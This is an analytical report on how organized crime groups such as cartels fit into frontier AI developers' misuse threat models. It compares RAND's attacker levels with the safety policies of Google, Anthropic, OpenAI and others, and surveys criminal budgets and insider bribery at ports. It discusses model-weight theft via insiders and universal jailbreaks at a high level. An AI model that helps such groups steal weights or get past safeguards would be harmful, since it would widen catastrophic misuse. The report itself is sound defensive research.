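# Organized crime groups as a mid-resourced threat actor for frontier AI misuse

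## What is an organized crime group, and why would an AI threat model need to know?

An organized crime group is a lasting group of three or more people who commit serious crimes together for profit. Examples include Mexican drug cartels, the Italian mafias, the fraud compounds of Southeast Asia and ransomware gangs. Police and criminologists have long studied such groups, but people who study AI misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, tend to think first of lone amateurs, terrorist cells and the intelligence services of large states. They often rank these attackers on a single scale from novice to state, on which money and skill rise together. A cartel doesn't fit this scale well, because it can have a great deal of money and hardly any scientists.

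### The UN definition

The United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, adopted in 2000, defines an organized crime group in Article 2. It is a "structured group of three or more persons" that exists for a period of time and acts in concert with the aim of committing serious crimes, or certain offences set out in the convention, to obtain "a financial or other material benefit", directly or indirectly. The treaty had 194 parties by February 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Research Brief on Transnational Organized Crime* (2026), so nearly every government has accepted this definition.

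Most elements of the definition exclude some offenders. The minimum of three members excludes lone offenders and pairs. Under the convention, a group counts as "structured" as long as it did not form at random for the immediate commission of an offence. It needs no formal roles, steady membership or developed hierarchy, so a ransomware crew whose members know each other only by screen names can qualify. The group must also exist for a period of time, which excludes a crowd that loots a shop once, and its members must act in concert, which excludes people who merely commit similar crimes in the same town. The convention defines "serious crime" by a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison rather than by a list of offences. UNODC credits this open wording with keeping the treaty usable for newer kinds of crime, such as cyber-enabled fraud. The material benefit element matters most for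 AI misuse because it specifies the group's aim.

Criminologists often add other features to the definition of organized crime, such as violence, corruption, an internal hierarchy or a code of conduct. The convention requires none of these, and UNODC notes that some groups, including drug traffickers, can operate without violence. The definition also sets no threshold of wealth or skill, so three car thieves who work together for a year can meet it, as does the Sinaloa Cartel. It is useful for specifying an aim and a minimum of continuity, but it doesn't indicate how capable an attacker is.

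Some specialists think the concept is outdated. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, notes that the states behind the convention never defined "organized crime" and that the worry in the 1990s was mafia-style groups. It says a single cybercriminal with the right tools can now make more money than an entire drug gang. Someone working alone still falls outside the convention's definition of a group. *The Changing Face of Organised Crime*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, similarly criticizes the 2000 framework for assuming that groups had a hierarchy, a territory and one main commodity.

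### Kinds of group

UNODC places organized crime groups on a continuum between trade and governance. Trade-oriented groups make their money from transactions. They are flat and flexible, often have no name, and seldom need to hold territory or use much violence. Governance-oriented groups want to control a place or a market. They levy taxes, settle disputes and use their reputation for violence to keep that control.

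A trafficking organization mainly moves drugs, people or goods, and can sit anywhere on that continuum. A cartel is a large trafficking organization, and the biggest Mexican cartels both trade and govern. A mafia sits near the governance end because it sells protection and order or forces them on people. It often recruits through kinship or shared background. Both kinds of group can have plenty of money and many people who know how to move things past a border. UNODC estimates that trafficking in opiates and methamphetamine along the Balkan route sent between $3.4 billion and $6.9 billion a year across borders in 2019–2022, though it warns that data on illicit economies are poor. Apart from drug chemistry, neither business depends much on research.

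Scam operations are more like factories, relying far more on scripts, volume and cheap labor than on engineers. Groups run them from guarded compounds, many of them in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked workers to defraud strangers online. UNODC cites estimates that online scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023.

Cybercrime syndicates make their money from hacking, ransomware or data theft. They often work in loose networks that form around one project and then dissolve, though UNODC also finds groups with a firmer hierarchy. Their members have technical skill, which can be considerable. Will Lyne, Jamie MacColl and Jason Nurse, writing in the journal issue that RUSI introduces, see the gap between criminal and state hackers narrowing. So the claim that organized crime lacks technical talent is roughly right for cartels and mafias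 but wrong for ransomware crews. Crime as a service, the sale or rental of criminal tools and skills to other criminals, makes this distinction less clear, because a trafficker can pay for skills that no member of the group has.

All of these groups differ from terrorists in their aims. *When Crime Becomes Terror*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the two by political objectives, which terrorist groups have by definition, while transnational crime groups mostly want profit. But their tactics have converged, and Mexican cartels now use bomb-carrying drones, improvised explosives and videos of killings. The difference in aims might still matter in practice. CSIS argues that deterrence should work better on traffickers than on ideologues, because traffickers want to live comfortably and enjoy their money.

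But a group that seeks profit can still be political. In an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), West Point's terrorism journal, Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution described a group in Michoacán that tells teachers what to teach. She argued that many of the old distinctions between criminal and terrorist groups have not held for a long time, and said that most criminal rulers want to control a government rather than topple it. She did keep one distinction: Latin American crime groups have committed spectacular violence at home, such as Pablo Escobar's bombing of an Avianca airliner in 1989, but they have not gone abroad to strike a distant enemy. The only major crime group she could name that had done so was India's D-Company.

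Profit-seeking groups can still be deadly. UNODC roughly estimates that organized crime groups have killed about 95,000 people a year since 2000, compared with about 16,000 a year killed by terrorists. Much of the killing by organized crime groups comes from fighting rivals and enforcing control. Whether a profit-seeking group would ever want a weapon of mass harm is a separate question.

Lone offenders and state agencies are easier to tell apart from crime groups. A lone offender may have any motive and sometimes real skill, but has only one person's time and usually one person's savings. A state agency has strategic aims, a public budget, trained researchers and its own government's protection. There is still some overlap. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime describes states that use criminals for sanctions evasion, cybercrime, sabotage and assassination, so a crew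 that works for money ends up serving a state's political aim.

### Cartels on the terrorist list

Since 2025 U.S. law has treated some of these groups as terrorists. In his executive order of January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump described international cartels as a threat "beyond that posed by traditional organized crime" (*Designating Cartels and Other Organizations as Foreign Terrorist Organizations*, Federal Register, 2025). A month later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio designated the first eight groups, including the Sinaloa and Jalisco New Generation cartels (*Foreign Terrorist Organization Designations of Tren de Aragua, Mara Salvatrucha*, State Department, 2025). The United States added the Juárez Cartel and Los Viagras in July 2026 (Verza, *US designates 2 new Mexican cartels as foreign terrorist organizations*, 2026). By September the list included 21 Latin American and Caribbean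 groups (*Trump list of U.S.-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*, PBS News, 2026). In November the State Department added Guatemala's Los Lorenzanas, and the Treasury sanctioned two more Guatemalan groups as terrorists (Nagle, *Treasury and State Department Designate Three Guatemalan Drug Trafficking Groups as Terrorists*, 2026).

A profit-seeking business can end up on this list because the law offers two ways to qualify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025), a group must be foreign, it must threaten US nationals or the country's defense, foreign relations or economic interests, and it must engage in "terrorist activity" or "terrorism", or keep the capability and intent to do so. One statute defines terrorism as politically motivated violence, while another defines terrorist activity by specific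 violent acts, such as hijackings and assassinations, with little weight given to motive. A cartel that murders officials to protect a smuggling route can therefore apparently qualify by its acts alone.

Felbab-Brown told CTC Sentinel that the designation's main effect is to open a role for the US military, in intelligence and potentially in direct action, and that it also made cartel cases a higher priority for intelligence agencies and prosecutors. The designation also affects outsiders, because anyone under US jurisdiction who knowingly gives a listed group "material support" commits a crime. *Designating Cartels as Terrorists Has Sweeping Legal Consequences* (Mehra and Tomaszewski, 2026) notes that the term covers services and logistics as well as money, and that each violation carries up to 20 years in prison. An American AI company that knowingly sold its services to the Sinaloa Cartel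 would presumably now face the same statute as one that sold them to al-Qaida.

Mexico's government has long objected, ThePrint reported, that the cartels pursue profit rather than political ends. The Sinaloa Cartel trafficked drugs for money both before and after its designation as a terrorist group, so the label is no longer a reliable guide to motive. Mehra and Tomaszewski, who work for a network of nonprofits and oppose the policy, want the law to separate terrorism from organized crime by motive, while CSIS would prefer to define terrorism by its methods. An AI threat model should probably consider both, because motive affects which harms a group would attempt and method affects which it could carry out.

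### Putting an actor into a risk estimate

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A developer that wants to prevent misuse of one starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might cause a harm, by what path and with what resources. Developers can't test against every possible attacker, so they sort attackers into tiers and treat everyone in a tier alike when designing tests and safeguards. They then try to estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's ability to cause harm from using the model, compared with not having it. If a group could soon have learned the same thing from a hired expert, the model gives it little uplift, however good the answer.

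Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their estimates from four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

They distinguish three kinds of uplift. A model can make an attack more likely to succeed, let attackers launch more attacks, or bring larger and better defended victims within reach. Before estimating anything, they specify the actor, the target and the method of attack. They grade actors on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND, which runs from amateurs to the top operations of leading states. They don't give intent its own factor because they take it to follow from the actor and the method. Intent still affects the result, because an actor who does not want to cause a given harm makes no attempts, which makes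 the product of the factors zero however capable the model is.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised expected harm in seven of nine cyberattack scenarios. All four factors contributed, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more, which is a reason not to assume that novices are always the main concern. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their estimates cover only economic damage and assume that attackers already have full access to the model's dangerous capabilities, which a real group would first have to obtain.

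Suppose three kinds of attacker all steal data and extort its owners, and all three get the same new AI model. The threat from that model would depend heavily on which kind of attacker was using it.

| Attacker | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Damage per success | Chance of success without and with the model | Expected yearly harm without and with the model | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
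| Lone offenders | 2,000 | 1 | $100,000 | 1%, 3% | $2 million, $6 million | $4 million |
| Crime groups without hackers of their own | 20 | 10 | $2 million | 10%, 30% | $40 million, $120 million | $80 million |
| State agencies | 2 | 5 | $10 million | 60%, 63% | $60 million, $63 million | $3 million |

The model triples the chance of success for both lone offenders and crime groups, but it adds twenty times as much harm when groups use it, because each of their successes does twenty times the damage. A developer who tested only with novices would notice the tripling but miss most of the harm, and one who looked only at states would conclude that the model makes little difference.

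The crime groups' figures rest on a guess, though. If these groups can already hire good hackers, the model might raise their chance of success only from 10% to 11%, and the added harm would fall to $4 million, no more than for lone offenders. It is hard to know what such a group could do without the model, and how much of what it lacks a model could supply.

Cartels and mafias are hard to classify as threat actors, and the usual tiers do not help much. Developers should not group them with amateurs or with states, because they have money, patience and officials on their payroll but mostly lack laboratories and research staff. They look more like a mid-resourced actor, an attacker with far more money and organization than an individual or a small cell but far less technical capacity than a leading state.

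## Where do existing threat models place organized crime?

A hypothetical cartel can show how published threat models treat organized crime. It has $50 million to spend on a new venture, bribes customs officers and police commanders, employs hundreds of people who can move goods quietly, and can wait two years for results. None of its members can break into a computer network, and its only scientists are a few drug chemists. To plan for this group, an AI developer would first have to decide what kind of attacker the group is.

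### RAND's five levels

Google, Anthropic, and Murray and colleagues all draw on the same scale of attackers, which RAND (2024) designed specifically for protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity. Each level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system can probably stop attacks of that kind.

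| Level | Kind of operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | World-renowned criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
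| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, which can run over 100 such operations a year |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top institutions | Rare operations with immense resources, even for the most advanced states |

RAND's OC levels take account of headcount, expertise, infrastructure, money and time. At OC2, for example, RAND assumes one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and personal equipment (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). RAND calls the scale "monotonic", meaning that each level by definition includes all the capacities of the levels below it.

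RAND's OC levels describe operations rather than organizations. A capable hacking group can count as OC3 when it works patiently on a chosen target and as OC2 when it attacks whoever is exposed. RAND therefore doesn't need a separate category for cartels, since in principle the people, budget and time behind a cartel's operation determine its level.

Organized crime appears by name in OC3, a level that includes both a ransomware crew full of experienced hackers and a single angry employee who has a login but may not know how to hack. RAND explains that it grouped them because robust defenses against them cost about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes both sets of measures. Attackers in OC3 are therefore about equally expensive to stop, but they needn't be alike in any other way.

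RAND also lists 38 methods for stealing weights and rates the feasibility of each at every level on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rating reflects whichever member of the level is best at that method. The OC3 ratings therefore describe a composite attacker that probably matches no real group, because it combines the hacking skill of the best syndicate with the access of an employee.

The hypothetical cartel does not fit any single operational capacity (OC) level in "Securing AI Model Weights". Its budget is 5,000 times the OC2 limit, but it is worse at hacking than the hobbyists at OC1. Some of the report's 38 attack methods need little or no computer skill, such as bribery, extortion, getting a recruit hired and armed break-ins, and the cartel has years of practice at several of these. It would still need new insiders at an AI company, because a customs officer on its payroll has no access to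 model weights.

RAND's experts disagreed most about human intelligence and physical access, the methods that would suit a cartel. They disagreed relatively little about ordinary hacking, and they agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

### Why one scale can't hold both money and skill

A single ranking of attackers works only if the ones with more money also have at least as much skill. Suppose a ransomware crew has $1 million and ten good hackers, while a cartel has $50 million and none. The cartel has more money but less skill, so neither is stronger overall. Such a ranking is called a partial order, because some pairs can't be ranked. Putting the crew and the cartel on one scale requires deciding how much money is worth how much skill, which depends on the crime.

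RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access, and that it has simplified these into one scale to allow rough comparisons. It advises readers to find the level that best fits the operation they fear and adjust their defenses where the fit is poor.

The simplification does little harm when the goal is to protect weights. A company that rounds the cartel up to OC3 and builds its defenses to SL3 will be ready for both bribery and hacking. If the cartel turns out to be unable to hack, the company will have more network security than it needed against this attacker, but it probably wanted that security anyway.

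Rounding up is more dangerous when estimating misuse, which is outside the scope of RAND's report. If an analyst rates the cartel as OC3 because of its money and its talent for corruption, the rating also implies that it has experienced hackers. The model may then seem to add little, because the cartel could supposedly have done the hacking already. Rounding down to OC1 gets the skill right but implies a small budget and a few attempts on easy victims. In the formula from Murray and colleagues, rounding up risks understating how much the model improves the chance of success, while rounding down understates the number of attempts and the damage from each.

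### Google's "low to medium resourced actors"

AI developers publish their own threat models in frontier safety policies, which state what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026), a model reaches the critical level for CBRN weapons when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", relative to a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 also adds a lower level for the same actors, which covers a risk of significant but not severe harm.

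Google doesn't define "low to medium". A cartel with $50 million is presumably too rich to count if the phrase refers to money, but it might count as medium if the phrase refers to overall capacity, including scientists and laboratories. A tester choosing volunteers and a budget for an experiment would need to know which reading is right.

The ambiguity also affects Google's reasoning about security. Google recommends "Security level 2+" for models at the critical CBRN level. It argues that theft of the weights could do great damage, but that the low to medium resourced actors who would probably gain the most uplift are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of RAND's OC3 groups. This makes sense for amateurs, who lack both scientific knowledge and the means to steal the weights from Google. The cartel lacks only the knowledge, so it could gain a lot from a model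 and might be able to bribe or threaten someone who has access to one.

Google's recommendation suits organized crime better than its argument does. RAND's SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Google takes SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". These measures may include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks, and exercises in which testers play well-resourced adversaries. The changelog for version 3.1 describes this as an enhanced level of security for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds.

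A company can sensibly guard against a thief it considers unlikely, so there is no strict contradiction here. But Google's policy mentions well-resourced non-state actors only as groups that might steal a model, not as groups that might misuse one through an ordinary account.

Google's cyber threshold doesn't specify a type of attacker. A model reaches it by providing enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. A cartel therefore doesn't have to fit any category, but testers get no guidance on whose skills and budget to assume.

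### Anthropic's graduates and well-resourced teams

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) comes closer to separating money from skill. A model crosses the policy's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

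Another threshold concerns novel weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a "well-resourced team" could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs. The company says it has in mind teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors.

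A cartel with millions of dollars but mediocre scientists falls between the known-weapons and novel-weapons thresholds. Its drug chemists might match the "basic technical backgrounds" of the known-weapons threshold, but when Anthropic describes the safety case a developer should make there, it refers to "individual users and relatively small teams", and a cartel has hundreds of employees. The cartel has the budget for the novel-weapons threshold but lacks the PhDs.

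This gap may matter because the cartel can pay for equipment, outside advice and repeated attempts, and so may need less help from a model than a lone graduate would. A model too weak to make the graduate dangerous could then still be enough for the cartel, and a test with ordinary graduates would not cover that case. The size of this effect depends on what holds attackers back. Anthropic considers scarce expertise the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons, and if that is right, extra money wouldn't much reduce the help an attacker needs from a model. It could reduce it considerably for crimes where the main obstacle is equipment, staff or persistence.

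Anthropic's description of the stronger attacker has changed quickly. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". Zhang reports that by February 2026, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help such programs to this degree. The April 2026 version of the policy gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example, and Anthropic revised the threshold again in May. The wording no longer requires a state, so a crime group that recruited the right people could fit the description, though Anthropic doesn't use organized crime as its example.

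Assumptions about attackers have also shaped Anthropic's security. In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threat model for ASL-3, its package of protections for models that could help with known weapons. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) than from theft. It also said that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model.

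That argument is reasonable if the threat is thousands of amateurs, one of whom might succeed. It is weaker for a single group with money and patience, because such a group needs the model only for itself. Anthropic currently recommends stricter security for novel weapons, roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For known weapons, it still asks mainly for precautions against "opportunistic theft".

### OpenAI's novices and experts

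In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the biological and chemical thresholds depend on the actor's skill alone. A model reaches "High" if it gives "novice" actors meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

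The cartel fits OpenAI's threat model more easily than Google's or Anthropic's, because OpenAI sets no limit on the novice's budget. A drug chemist with $50 million behind him is still a novice in biology. But the definition gives testers no reason to choose a funded team over a student with a laptop. OpenAI does say that it wants to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model, but its examples of malicious users are professional hackers who automate cyberattacks and terrorists who use a model to debug a biological weapon, which leaves out a criminal business with no hackers.

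In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It largely repeats the older document's novice and expert categories for CBRN weapons, but adds a new kind of attacker for cyberattacks. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to larger operations. This is a step toward recognizing groups, but the cartel is a large organization with no hacking department, and a tester can't tell from size alone whether its scale or its lack of hackers matters.

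The newer document also covers smaller harms, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A profit-seeking group could conceivably reach the lower threshold with a single extortion attack that did more damage than intended, but it is much harder to see a business reason for reaching the higher one.

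These categories may not last. When OpenAI (2026) released the companion document, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, gave preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1 the company confirmed that Astra met the threshold, a judgment it still made using the *Preparedness Framework*.

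According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. If a model can do that, a user's hacking skill becomes a poor guide to how dangerous they are. A cartel with no hackers and a ransomware crew would look more alike than they do on RAND's scale, provided both could get past the safeguards. They would still differ in how much they could spend, whom they wanted to attack and what they could do with the access they gained.

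### Twelve developers' descriptions of attackers

For a master's project at Tsinghua University in June 2026, Zhang surveyed the frontier safety policies of twelve developers, using the versions in force on April 21, 2026. He collected every description of an attacker he could find, covering CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The twelve developers include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Five of the other nine describe an attacker in some way, including Magic, a startup that builds AI for coding, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi.

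| Developer and date of policy | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | "Low and moderate skill actors" and small cells of them; "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors"; "a group with extensive resources" | No attacker as such; compares the model with expert teams working for a month or more |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Experts with PhD-level education; medium-skilled people with, for example, a science education | Low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
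| Amazon, February 2025 | "A non-subject matter expert" | A moderately skilled person, for example with an undergraduate's understanding of the field |
| Magic, July 2024 | A malicious non-expert or expert | A malicious expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |
| G42, February 2025 | A person with introductory biology experience; "a determined actor" | "A determined actor" |

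Amazon describes actors only by skill, so the cartel would count as a non-expert regardless of its money. Microsoft mentions resources once, together with expertise. Meta also combines the two in its "well-resourced group of high-skilled actors", but it refers separately to "a group with extensive resources" without specifying skill, which is about as close as any of the large developers comes to describing the cartel. Meta also wants its testers to consider what attackers can pay and whether they can get computing power, restricted materials or laboratories.

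The undergraduate in Magic's policy is the most useful attacker in the table, because Magic specifies his modest skill, large budget and deadline separately. The policy's test is whether he would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The description would need hardly any change to fit a cartel member who had studied computer science. It is only one sentence in a small company's 2024 policy, but it shows that a developer can describe a rich attacker with limited skill without inventing a new theory.

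Zhang found that companies' descriptions of attackers are inconsistent in what they cover and often too vague to use. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker in either domain, and Anthropic describes none for cyberattacks. Companies that use terms such as "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" often leave them undefined. Several of the same companies say they want their tests to be realistic, but Zhang points out that a test can only be realistic for a particular attacker. For example, a test that gives someone a week of free access to a model may represent a student fairly well but a cartel poorly.

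The survey also has little information on open-weight developers, which matters for assessing crime groups because these companies can't monitor users or withdraw access once they have released a model. Most of the developers in the survey keep their weights private, and major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they are worried about.

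### Keeping the resources apart

STIX 2.1, a standard format that cybersecurity analysts use to exchange information about threats, avoids part of the problem by labeling an attacker's type, role and sophistication separately. Its types include criminals, hackers and terrorists, its roles include "sponsor", and its sophistication levels run from "none" to "strategic". An analyst could label the cartel a criminal sponsor with no technical sophistication instead of placing it halfway between a hobbyist and a spy agency. But Zhang notes that these labels mainly help analysts share intelligence and don't form a graded scale for designing AI tests. He proposes rating attackers on six separate attributes, including money and technical skill.

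The separation would change how a test counts success. Zhang asks whether developers should use pass@5 or pass@100, which measure how often a model solves a task at least once in 5 or 100 tries. If every try has the same chance of success, *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task 2% of the time. An amateur who can make only five tries has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A group that can make 100 tries has about an 87% chance, with the same model and no more skill. A developer that reported only pass@5 might reasonably conclude that the model wasn't yet dangerous, and that could be right for the amateur.

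The calculation overstates the cartel's chances, though, because it assumes that someone can tell which of the 100 tries worked. In a break-in this is often obvious, since the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. In a laboratory it may take an expert to recognize a useless result, so a group without one may pay for 100 tries and get 100 failures. Tries may also fail for the same reason each time, in which case further spending adds little. OpenAI suggests testing safeguards by measuring "success per resources", or how often testers get past the defenses for a given outlay, which could help here. A developer could run the same test with a fixed level of skill and several budgets. If success rose steeply with the budget, it would be worth testing separately for a rich group without experts. If it hardly rose at all, the existing tests with novices would probably be enough.

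## What does a large crime group have, and what does it lack?

To test a model with a criminal's budget, evaluators need to know roughly how much one group could spend on one project that might fail. Published estimates of criminal revenue are not much help. UNODC puts the illicit drug trade at hundreds of billions of dollars a year worldwide, but that total rests on poor data, covers everyone from large exporters to street dealers, and measures sales rather than profit.

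### Money

Court cases get closer to that figure. An Antwerp court sentenced Omar G., a fugitive in Dubai, to 20 years in prison for trafficking 42 consignments of cocaine between November 2019 and February 2021. According to The Brussels Times' *Wanted Port of Antwerp drug trafficker sentenced to 20 years in prison*, the drugs weighed at least 26 tonnes and had a street value of €1.3 billion, and the court confiscated €400 million in illicit assets. Street value overstates an importer's earnings because it is based on the price users pay, and the importer also has to pay suppliers, transporters and corrupt port staff. The confiscation is a better guide to the network's wealth, though it doesn't show how much Omar G. could have spent at short notice.

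Traffickers also have high running costs. Kompania Bello, an Albanian-speaking cocaine network that police in several countries broke up, paid another criminal group 22% to 27% of the money it transferred to its South American suppliers. UNODC lists salaries, legal fees and support for the families of arrested members among the network's other expenses. The network financed new shipments from the proceeds of old ones, so a large part of its money was probably already committed. Authorities seized €5.5 million in the case, presumably a small fraction of the network's turnover.

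The best evidence of what a group can spend may be what it has paid to solve a single problem. According to The Maritime Executive's *Spanish Police Bust Major Cocaine Smuggling Syndicate*, the leader of a speedboat smuggling ring in Spain allegedly gave more than $14 million to the family of a gang member who had died in a crash, to buy their silence. If that is right, at least one trafficker could find $14 million for something that moved no drugs. A budget of $10 million for a speculative project therefore seems plausible for the richest trafficking organizations. The hypothetical cartel's $50 million is harder to support, though possible for a network with assets like Omar G.'s.

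### Logistics, territory and time

The speedboat ring, which police believe brought 57 tonnes of cocaine into Europe in 2025, had built infrastructure at sea. It kept platforms where boat crews could rest and change over, and it used smaller boats to deliver fuel and food and to look out for patrols. Kompania Bello's strengths were more commercial. It used front export companies in Ecuador, had contacts working in ports at both ends of the route, and placed members in Antwerp, Rotterdam and Bremen. It also carried out what UNODC calls feasibility studies before choosing a port of arrival. A group like this could probably buy unusual equipment through a company and move it across several borders without attracting much attention.

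One group seldom owns the whole drug supply chain. UNODC describes service providers that collect cocaine from ports, arrange transport or guard shipments for a fee, without owning the drugs. Crediting a single cartel with the entire route would therefore overstate its capabilities. But a group doesn't need to do itself what it can hire others to do, and it can easily judge whether it got what it paid for, because the shipment either arrives or doesn't.

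Some groups also control territory, which gives them somewhere to work with little fear of a police raid. Gangs held about 85% of Port-au-Prince in 2024, according to UNODC, and armed groups in the Mekong region protect scam compounds. But many large traffickers control no territory, and controlling it does not provide a group with trained people.

Crime groups can be patient, and some outlast their leaders. Kassa and Costa (2025), in *Corruption as a facilitator of drug trafficking in the port of Rotterdam*, describe the network of Ridouan Taghi, who at his peak imported an estimated third of the cocaine entering the Netherlands through that port. The network kept importing cocaine after his arrest. But smuggling brings frequent rewards. Omar G.'s 42 consignments averaged about one every eleven days, whereas a research project might earn nothing for two years. A group's success at smuggling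 is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate such a long wait.

### Insiders

Rotterdam handles about 7.5 million containers a year. According to 2019 figures, customs scanned about 40,000 of them and opened 6,500, choosing them by risk profile. Customs now checks every container from Latin America, which makes a person who can influence or evade the checks more valuable. Kassa and Costa, who reviewed Dutch court cases and interviewed five experts, argue that better detection has increased the demand for insiders. This is the prevailing view, but they acknowledge that an earlier study could not firmly establish that more effective enforcers are more prone to corruption.

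The best-known insider is Gerrit G., a Rotterdam customs officer who helped select containers for checks. Traffickers paid him 7.5% of the value of the drugs he let through, and he took their containers out of the checking system, according to Dutch News' *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role in Rotterdam drugs route* (2017). The court convicted him over two shipments totaling 3,400 kilograms of cocaine, as NL Times reported in *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam port* (2017). Traffickers can pay a percentage fee out of a successful delivery, so they don't have to risk much money beforehand. A group that pays a bribe of several million euros therefore wouldn't necessarily invest the same amount in an experiment.

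Traffickers often recruit through people the official already trusts. In one Rotterdam case, two smugglers reached a customs officer through his wife's brother and met him at a motorway petrol station. In another, a trafficker approached the son of a customs official, who asked his mother for information about containers. Kassa and Costa also mention connections through sports clubs and old schools. Some groups send associates into police or customs training so that they can make a career there.

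In another intercepted conversation, a trafficker had arranged every part of a cocaine import except a way past the container scanner. He urged a customs officer who had left the relevant department to go back, find a contact there or apply for another useful post, and he promised €1 million for each successful job. Investigators later found a printed list of scanning staff at her home. She was useful almost entirely because of the systems and colleagues she could reach, and she had lost most of that access when she transferred.

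The pay varies enormously. A defendant in one Rotterdam case put the price at €2 million for customs officers and €500,000 for logistics and the men who unloaded the drugs. An employee in Antwerp took €10,000 to help a hired hacker get into a port company's systems, according to TechNadu's *Dutch Hacker Sentenced to Seven Years for Rotterdam & Antwerp Port Cyberattacks*. The price probably depends on how much the person controls in their job and how easily the group could replace them.

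Port workers and guards have supplied more physical help. A Rotterdam worker had containers from suspicious countries placed next to containers from trusted ones, so that others could move cocaine into containers that customs had already released. NL Times' *Port worker gets 6 years for cocaine trafficking* (2019) quotes the court as saying that his employer had paid him well precisely to prevent corruption. In Antwerp, a security officer turned the cameras away during a container swap. His messages, described in The Brussels Times' *Security officer goes from acquittal to four years in prison for drug trafficking*, suggest that he was happy to help. Elsewhere in the port, a trafficker's partner passed on logistical information from the company where she worked, according to The Brussels Times' *Prison sentence for uncle of 11-year-old shot dead in Antwerp*.

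The largest alleged bribes went to Óscar Sánchez Gil, who headed the Madrid police's fraud and anti-money-laundering division until shortly before his arrest in 2024. Police found €20 million in cash in the walls of his house, according to CBS News' *Spain arrests top police officer after over $21 million found at his home*. Investigators say he took more than €30 million to help bring in at least 37 containers of cocaine, according to The Olive Press' *How Spain's former top police chief made €30 million by feeding information to drug gangs* (2026). That is roughly €800,000 a container, close to the €1 million on offer in Rotterdam. By July the alleged total had reached at least 73 tonnes, worth more than €2.5 billion, according to O'Donoghue (2026), in *Ex-head of Spanish police AML unit accused of facilitating €2.5bn in drug shipments*. These allegations have not been proven at trial,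 but the cash found in his house is strong evidence for them.

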